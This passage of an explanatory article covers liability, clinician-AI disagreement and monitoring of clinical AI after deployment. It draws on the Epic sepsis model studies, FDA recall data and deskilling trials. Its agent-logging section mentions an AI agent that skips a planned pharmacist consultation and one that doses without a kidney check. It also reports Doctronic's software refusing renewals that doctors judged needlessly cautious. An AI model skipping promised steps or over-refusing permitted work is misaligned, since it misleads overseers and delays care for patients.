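- **Process.** Each group keeps records of how it worked, including its decisions and trade-offs, so that auditors can review them.
- **Decision.** The AI team and the clinicians answer jointly for what happens to the patient, because the AI influences the decision even when a clinician makes it.

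They see explainability mainly as a way for clinicians and developers to share information at the decision tier, not as a complete solution. If a radiologist can see that the software keeps ignoring bleeds near the skull, she can report that fault to the developer, which can then act on it.

Joint accountability describes well how the missed bleed happened, but the framework gives no rule for dividing compensation. If everyone is accountable, each group may also wait for another to act. Bagave and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the framework empirically. It would work better if the hospital's contract with the developer said in advance who investigates a mistake, who must hand over which records, and who compensates the patient while the hospital and developer argue about their shares.

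### The new European product liability rules

Few injured Europeans have used product liability law. Wei and colleagues cite an evaluation that found only 547 court cases in 25 EU member states between 2000 and 2016. Legal costs are high and rise with the complexity of the technology, which is one reason patients often claim against the doctor or hospital instead.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive should make claims against developers easier. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and a developer can be liable for a defect it introduces through an update. A hospital that substantially modifies the software outside the developer's control could take on a manufacturer's liability. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules.

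The patient must still prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and logs. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the software was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume that it exists. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

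She therefore shouldn't have to explain how a neural network missed her bleed. The developer may now need that explanation more than she does, because it could help rebut a presumption that its software was at fault.

It is uncertain whether software that misses a bleed is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but Wei and colleagues suggest that failing to find a lesion might count as poor performance instead. That distinction is hard to maintain for a system that issues reports on its own, because patients are safe only if it performs well. Still, no software finds every bleed, so a single miss wouldn't prove a defect. A patient would have a stronger case if the software missed many more bleeds than the developer had claimed.

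The directive doesn't cover a doctor's or hospital's negligence in using the software, which remains a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Developers who accept liability

Developers of autonomous systems could also agree to be liable without waiting for a court to hold them liable. The AMA has argued since 2019 that these developers should accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses and carry suitable insurance. Digital Diagnostics has said it takes responsibility for IDx-DR's diagnoses when clinics use the screener as intended.

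Holding the developer accountable is fair because the developer knows the most about the system's errors and can correct a fault for every clinic at once. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable because a clinician makes the final decision. That reason does not apply when no clinician reads the image.

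A developer's promise still has limits. It may not apply if the clinic took poor photographs or screened the wrong patients, and it is worth little if the company is small and uninsured. The developer may also have made the promise only to the clinic, in which case the clinic can recover its costs but the patient can't claim directly from the developer. A patient whose disease the software missed may not find out for years that she has a claim.

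### When the clinician and the system disagree

Fear of liability shouldn't decide what happens when a doctor disagrees with an AI. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine three proposed rules for such disagreements in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, using an invented case. A 75-year-old has a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather monitor the patient without drugs.

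When a doctor and an AI recommend different treatments, one proposal is that the doctor should defer to the AI because it draws on more data. But she knows things that data may not include, such as how ill the patient looks and that the patient fears another bleed. Another proposal is that she should overrule the AI, which supporters of meaningful human control say she must be able to do. But guidelines rarely specify when she should, and if she simply dismisses the output, she loses any useful information in it. Kempt and Nagel propose asking a second doctor, but this takes time the patient may not have, and the second doctor might suggest a third treatment.

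Pozzi and colleagues prefer to ask why the doctor and the system disagree. The two may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently or give priority to different risks. Here the system's advice is aimed at preventing another clot, while the doctor is trying to prevent a bleed. She might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested at first. Pozzi and colleagues also warn about false confirmation, where the doctor and the system agree but are both wrong, which none of the three rules would catch.

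They conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement. This is convincing for treatment choices, where there may be no single right answer. For a possible brain bleed, though, a hospital can sensibly set a rule in advance. If the radiologist sees a bleed the software missed, she should act on it. If the software flags one she can't see, she should get a quick second reading or repeat the scan, provided false alarms are rare enough to make this practical.

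The hospital should also record the disagreement and the doctor's reason at the time, since both will be hard to reconstruct after a lawsuit begins. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want rejecting the AI to be as easy as accepting it. The software could therefore log the doctor's first reading automatically and ask for one line of explanation whenever she and the AI differ, whichever answer she finally chooses.

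## What monitoring requires after deployment

A log of disagreements between doctors and their software is useful well before any lawsuit, because a rise in disagreements can be the first sign that the software has got worse. Clinical AI can drift, meaning that its performance changes after deployment because patients, equipment, practice or the software have changed. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives the example of models built before the COVID-19 pandemic, which performed unpredictably during it. According to the same article, nobody systematically re-evaluates most of the clinical AI tools now in use.

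### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, when guessing would score 0.5. Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic's documents gave figures of 0.76 to 0.83.

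At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about 12% of these alerts were correct. Many of the correct alerts came too late to be useful or gave doctors no new information. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 stays with an alert.

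Part of the gap between the two sets of figures came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis as correct on its own terms but thought billing codes were an imprecise way to define sepsis. A hospital therefore has to decide what counts as a case before it can measure a tool's accuracy.

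The model was a logistic regression, one of the methods Hildt counts as explainable by design, but it was also proprietary. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so an alert could come after their suspicion. Anyone who read the list of predictors could have noticed this problem without waiting for patient outcomes.

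The model may never have worked well in Michigan, so the 2021 study doesn't show that it drifted. A hospital that doesn't test software when it goes live can't later tell whether its performance has declined or was poor from the start. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

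Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees and tuned on each hospital's past patients. The 2026 study tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting the day each switched it on. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
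|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one on every measure at all four hospitals. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, so each hospital has to set its own threshold. The researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis before the score was considered reliable, because Epic advises against relying on it in the first hour unless a blood count is available. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

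Wong and colleagues also calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. They didn't measure whether the model saved lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### What recalls can and can't reveal

When a company corrects a faulty medical device or takes it off the market, the FDA lists the recall in a public database. Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched this database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Most of these recalls (109) concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all devices that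 reach the market by the same route.

The analysis counted a recall once for each device it affected, so a single fault could appear several times. The share of devices recalled is therefore a better guide than the number of recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it couldn't confirm the study's numbers.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 903 devices. Companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But only 43 of the devices had been recalled, and the researchers could not rule out chance after adjusting for other characteristics.

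Their finding about how people use devices is more useful for monitoring. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of problems in use, such as staff not operating the software as the manufacturer expected, and 31 of the other 872. These numbers are also small, and reports of a problem may themselves prompt a recall, but they suggest that a hospital should monitor how staff use the software as well as how accurate it is.

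A recall also depends on someone looking for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 analysis but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies have more devices in use or more staff to investigate complaints, either of which would reveal more faults.

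Incident reports have the same weakness. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence* rates them as low-quality evidence because people underreport problems, reports arrive late and nobody knows how many patients the device treated. People are especially unlikely to report drift. If a model that used to miss one cancer in ten now misses two in ten, each miss still looks like the kind of mistake everyone expected.

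### Whether doctors lose skill

A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI system's errors also needs to know whether those doctors' own skills are declining. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined only colonoscopies done without AI, by 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for the procedure. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage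 points.

Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could partly be chance, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. The study also had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

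A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
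| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 1,370 procedures in each phase to detect a change from 30% to 35%, and this trial reached that number only with both groups combined. For the experienced doctors alone, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to what happened in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. It is still uncertain whether AI made the Polish doctors worse, and a hospital has good reason to check its own doctors.

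Monitoring has to include measuring how doctors perform with the software switched off. Norwegian researchers could do this fairly easily because a national registry, Gastronet, already collects data on colonoscopy quality. A hospital without a registry could ask each doctor to do some unassisted procedures every month and combine the results across the department, since no single doctor does enough of them to show a change of a few points.

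### What to record at each level of autonomy

| Level of autonomy | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | the output, and a repeat measurement by a person in some cases | a growing difference between the two |
| Recommends an action | the clinician's first judgement, the output and the final decision | clinicians abandoning right answers more often |
| Acts under clinician supervision | each action, how long the supervisor had, and whether she stopped it | almost no interventions, even when the system is wrong |
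| Acts alone | each output, each case it refused, and a specialist's reading of a sample | more errors in the sample |

When a system makes recommendations, monitoring only the final decisions doesn't reveal enough. The invented figures below are for a hospital that follows 1,000 patients until it knows the right diagnosis for each.

| Doctor's first judgement | AI's recommendation | Patients | Final decision right |
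|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 780 | 780 |
| right | wrong | 70 | 45 |
| wrong | right | 110 | 60 |
| wrong | wrong | 40 | 2 |

The doctors' initial diagnoses were right for 850 patients and their final diagnoses for 887. The net gain of 37 comes from 62 patients whose diagnosis changed from wrong to right and 25 whose diagnosis changed from right to wrong. The hospital should review those 25 cases individually. If most of them involved a dangerous disease that the doctor ruled out because of the AI's output, while most of the 62 involved something minor, the AI may be doing more harm than good.

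The same table also gives early warning of drift. These doctors gave up a right answer in 25 of the 70 cases (36%) where the AI wrongly contradicted them. If the AI starts to make that kind of mistake twice as often and the doctors respond as before, they will give up a right answer in about 50 cases instead of 25. The hospital would see that the increase came from the software, because the doctors' rate would still be 36%.

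How often clinicians override a system is easier to measure but harder to interpret. A supervisor who stops one report in a thousand may be watching an excellent system or may no longer be paying attention. The hospital can find out by occasionally inserting an old scan with a known bleed and seeing whether she stops the report, provided a safeguard keeps the test result out of any real patient's record. The hospital should also record how many seconds she had for each case.

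### Why missed cases stay hidden

When a system acts alone, nobody makes a first judgement to compare with its output. Suppose a clinic uses an autonomous eye-screening system on 6,900 patients, of whom 69 (1%) have the disease. The system used to detect 90% of cases but now detects only 80%, so it finds 55 and misses 14.

If the clinic sends only the positive results to a specialist, she confirms 55 cases and never sees the 14 cases the software missed. The software flagged every confirmed case, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it detects, appears to be 100%. The clinic might notice that it has 55 confirmed cases instead of the usual 62, but a difference of seven could easily be due to chance.

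Someone therefore has to check patients whom the software cleared. If it correctly clears 90% of healthy people, the clinic has about 6,160 negative results, including 14 missed cases. A random sample of 500 would contain about one missed case, too few to tell whether the system has got worse. Reading all 6,160 would take a specialist about 205 hours at two minutes per photograph.

The clinic can find more missed cases by sampling more of the photographs that the software nearly classified as positive, where such cases are more likely. It then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the error rate. It should still take some photographs at random, or it would overlook diseased eyes that the software classifies as healthy with high confidence. It can also check whether any of the patients later received a diagnosis elsewhere, as the MASAI researchers did when they counted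 cancers found between screenings. This method covers everyone cheaply, but it is slow, and it misses patients who never go back to a doctor.

### How many cases a check needs

The 6,900 patients come from a sample-size calculation. The clinic wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the fall is real. The number of confirmed cases it needs is roughly

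(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 to the 80% chance of noticing. At 1% prevalence, the clinic has to screen about 6,900 patients to find 69 cases, and it has to identify every case, including those the software missed. An exact calculation gives a somewhat higher number.

A clinic that screens 200 patients a month would need almost three years. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes about 250 cases, which means screening about 25,000 patients. Most clinics can't do this alone, and a fault could harm patients for years before any single clinic had enough evidence to prove it.

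Checking subgroups is harder still. Wong and colleagues looked for differences in the sepsis model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major ones beyond those they would expect from each group's rate of sepsis. But only 32 Asian patients at Michigan and 53 Black patients in Oregon met the criteria for sepsis. It takes about 150 cases to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of cases a model catches. The four health systems together had 198 Asian patients with sepsis, which would be enough for one overall check but not to find a fault that affects Asian patients at only one system.

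The finding of no major difference is therefore weak evidence for the smallest groups. A hospital should report the number of cases in each subgroup check so that readers can tell whether the software serves a group well or the group is too small to judge.

### When acting on a prediction changes the result

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how clinicians act to prevent the outcome a model predicts, which can also distort the data used to evaluate the model. If an alert leads a nurse to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm, so the model looks less accurate when the hospital responds well.

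The 2026 sepsis study could have the opposite problem. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and if the patient's organs are failing for another reason, the alert is wrongly counted as a correct prediction. Patients with sepsis whom nobody treated aren't counted. The researchers found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

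Hiding a random share of alerts, as in the Copenhagen trial, would show what happens without them. This is hard to justify once a model has been shown to save lives, but much easier when a hospital first installs a model with no proven benefit.

### Logging what agents do

Logs should record each action an agent takes, the tool it uses, what the tool returns, the step it plans to take next and every case it passes to a person.

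Suppose an agent recommends doses of blood thinners and normally looks up the patient's kidney function first. The hospital changes its record system, and the lookup now fails in one case out of ten, but the agent still recommends a dose. Most of these doses are plausible, so the doctors who review them notice nothing. But in the log, the share of recommendations made without a kidney result has jumped from almost none to 10%, so the hospital can detect the problem within a day, before any patient bleeds.

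Recording an agent's intended next step lets someone stop an action before it happens. It also shows when an agent planned to consult a pharmacist but sent the order without doing so. When the two differ, reviewers should trust the record of actions over the stated plan.

Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, propose that AI agents be monitored for frequent overrides, abnormal patterns of actions, and differences in performance between groups of patients. They also want an agent's checks on its own work to be auditable, and want those checks to change its behaviour only under an update policy set in advance. Such a policy is sensible because an agent that kept adjusting itself would make earlier test results unreliable. Their article is an opinion piece from July 2026 and reports no data.

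The share of cases an agent passes to people doesn't show whether it is passing on the right ones. Doctronic's software declined to renew 28% of prescriptions, and its doctors thought nearly a third of those refusals too cautious. If the share fell to 15%, the software might be refusing fewer safe renewals, which would spare patients a needless wait, or it might be missing more dangerous ones. A reviewer has to read some of the cases the software passed to doctors and some of those it handled itself.

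Reading logs adds to the "second-order workload" that Mache and colleagues describe. Software can do the counting while people examine the exceptions and a sample of ordinary cases.

### What explanations add to monitoring

Explanations can sometimes reveal a change before anyone knows the patients' outcomes. Suppose a hospital calculates the weekly average Shapley value of each feature in its sepsis model. Its laboratory installs a new analyser that reads lactate slightly too high, and lactate's average contribution to the risk estimates rises the same week. Collecting enough confirmed sepsis cases to detect the change could take months.

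If nobody has altered the model, though, its explanations can change only when its inputs do, apart from any randomness in the explanation method. The hospital could have noticed the new analyser by tracking the average lactate result. The explanations have the advantage of showing which of several hundred changing inputs matter to this model.

Explanations can't reveal a change in how the inputs relate to patients' outcomes. Suppose the hospitals in the pneumonia example stopped sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The model would receive the same information about each patient, predict the same low risk and produce the same explanation, while more of these patients died. The hospitals could detect the danger only by tracking these patients' outcomes.

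A shift in the explanations can also be harmless. In winter, a hospital admits more patients with flu, and a model may correctly give more weight to breathing rate. The hospital should check the model's accuracy when the explanations shift, but shouldn't assume it has fallen. If the explanations aren't faithful to how the model works, they may lead the hospital to check the wrong thing first.

### Updates the hospital doesn't know about

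Many newer products depend on a language model that another company runs and can change at any time, so a hospital might get different answers from the same product from one day to the next. Even planned changes cause problems. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* identifies software changes as a notable cause of AI device recalls.

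A hospital can detect many such changes by running a fixed set of old cases through the system every night. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the hospital needs to know how many answers usually change. If two or three of 500 usually change and 40 change one night, the model has probably changed. The hospital should keep the cases secret from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the product to them. It should also log the model's version with every output and require advance notice of updates in its contract.

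This test can't detect changes in the patient population, because it uses a fixed set of old cases. A system could pass it every night and still do badly on a new group of patients.

In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model. According to Arnold & Porter, the possible controls range from documenting a change in the manufacturer's own quality records to getting the FDA's authorisation before making it. Predetermined change control plans fall between these two, letting a manufacturer describe certain future changes in advance and then make them without a new application. These plans suit a manufacturer that retrains its own model every year, but they are less suitable for changes that someone else decides on.

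The paper also suggests that companies that make language models could voluntarily file confidential information about them with the FDA. Device makers could then refer to these filings in their applications. This might speed up the FDA's review, but hospitals would not learn from the filings that a model had changed.

### When to suspend a system

Before a hospital starts using a system, it should decide what would make it suspend the system, since later it will have a reason to explain bad results away. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan in which the hospital reviews calibration (whether predicted risks match actual rates) and the AUC for each subgroup every quarter. It would revalidate the model if the AUC fell below 0.72 or the disease's prevalence shifted by more than 10%.

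Fixed thresholds like these are better than none, but they need to be defined carefully. If the "10%" is a relative change, a hospital with 1,000 patients a quarter and a true prevalence of 5% would exceed it by chance in about two quarters out of five. If it means ten percentage points, prevalence at that hospital would have to triple before anyone checked.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system never changes. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may ignore a real one. The hospital could use a sensitive limit to start an investigation and a stricter one to suspend the system. It could also suspend the system immediately after a single severe error that should never occur.

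A hospital can suspend one use of the software and keep another. If ChestLink began to miss too much, the hospital could have radiologists read the X-rays it classifies as normal, and still use it to decide which X-rays they read first. This requires enough radiologists who are still good at reading those X-rays. A hospital that dismissed radiologists when the software arrived, or whose radiologists are out of practice, may be unable to suspend the system safely.

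### Who should monitor, and who pays

*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-authorised AI products had plans for surveillance after deployment.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, but it set no new requirements. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists the topics, including performance measures, sources of data, what should trigger a reassessment and how people interact with the software.

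The 2026 paper is more specific about generative AI. It suggests repeating the standard tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and monitoring for drift. Both the tests and the reviews are needed, because repeating the tests can reveal that the model has changed, while reviewing real outputs can reveal that it performs badly on the hospital's own patients.

Lenz notes that existing guidance lets the FDA accept more uncertainty about some devices before launch in return for later monitoring, but that the agency has been reluctant to do so. It has reason for caution, since 108 of the 182 recalls in the 2025 analysis were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. If companies take that long to deal with known faults, promises of later monitoring are a poor substitute for testing before launch. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances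 expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data, which would give it a strong reason to collect them.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance for hospitals on the responsible use of AI. They ask hospitals to monitor the quality of their AI tools continuously and to report safety problems confidentially, so that others can learn from them. A hospital can follow this guidance without finding the 69 cases it would need to notice a serious fall in sensitivity.

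The 2026 sepsis study shows that hospitals can measure how a model performs in use on a large scale. Its four health systems analysed their records separately and combined only the results, so no patient data left any of them. But this was a research project, not a permanent programme, and it covered between two and about 17 months at each system. It also didn't test whether monitoring improves care.

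The FDA's paper leaves open how to divide the work between manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional bodies. It would make sense for the manufacturer to pay for repeated tests and for combining results, because it profits from every sale and can spread the cost over all its customers. The hospital should pay for checking its own staff's decisions, since it sets their workload. A small clinic that can't afford these checks should ask the manufacturer to include a specialist's review of sampled cases in the price, and choose another product if the manufacturer refuses.
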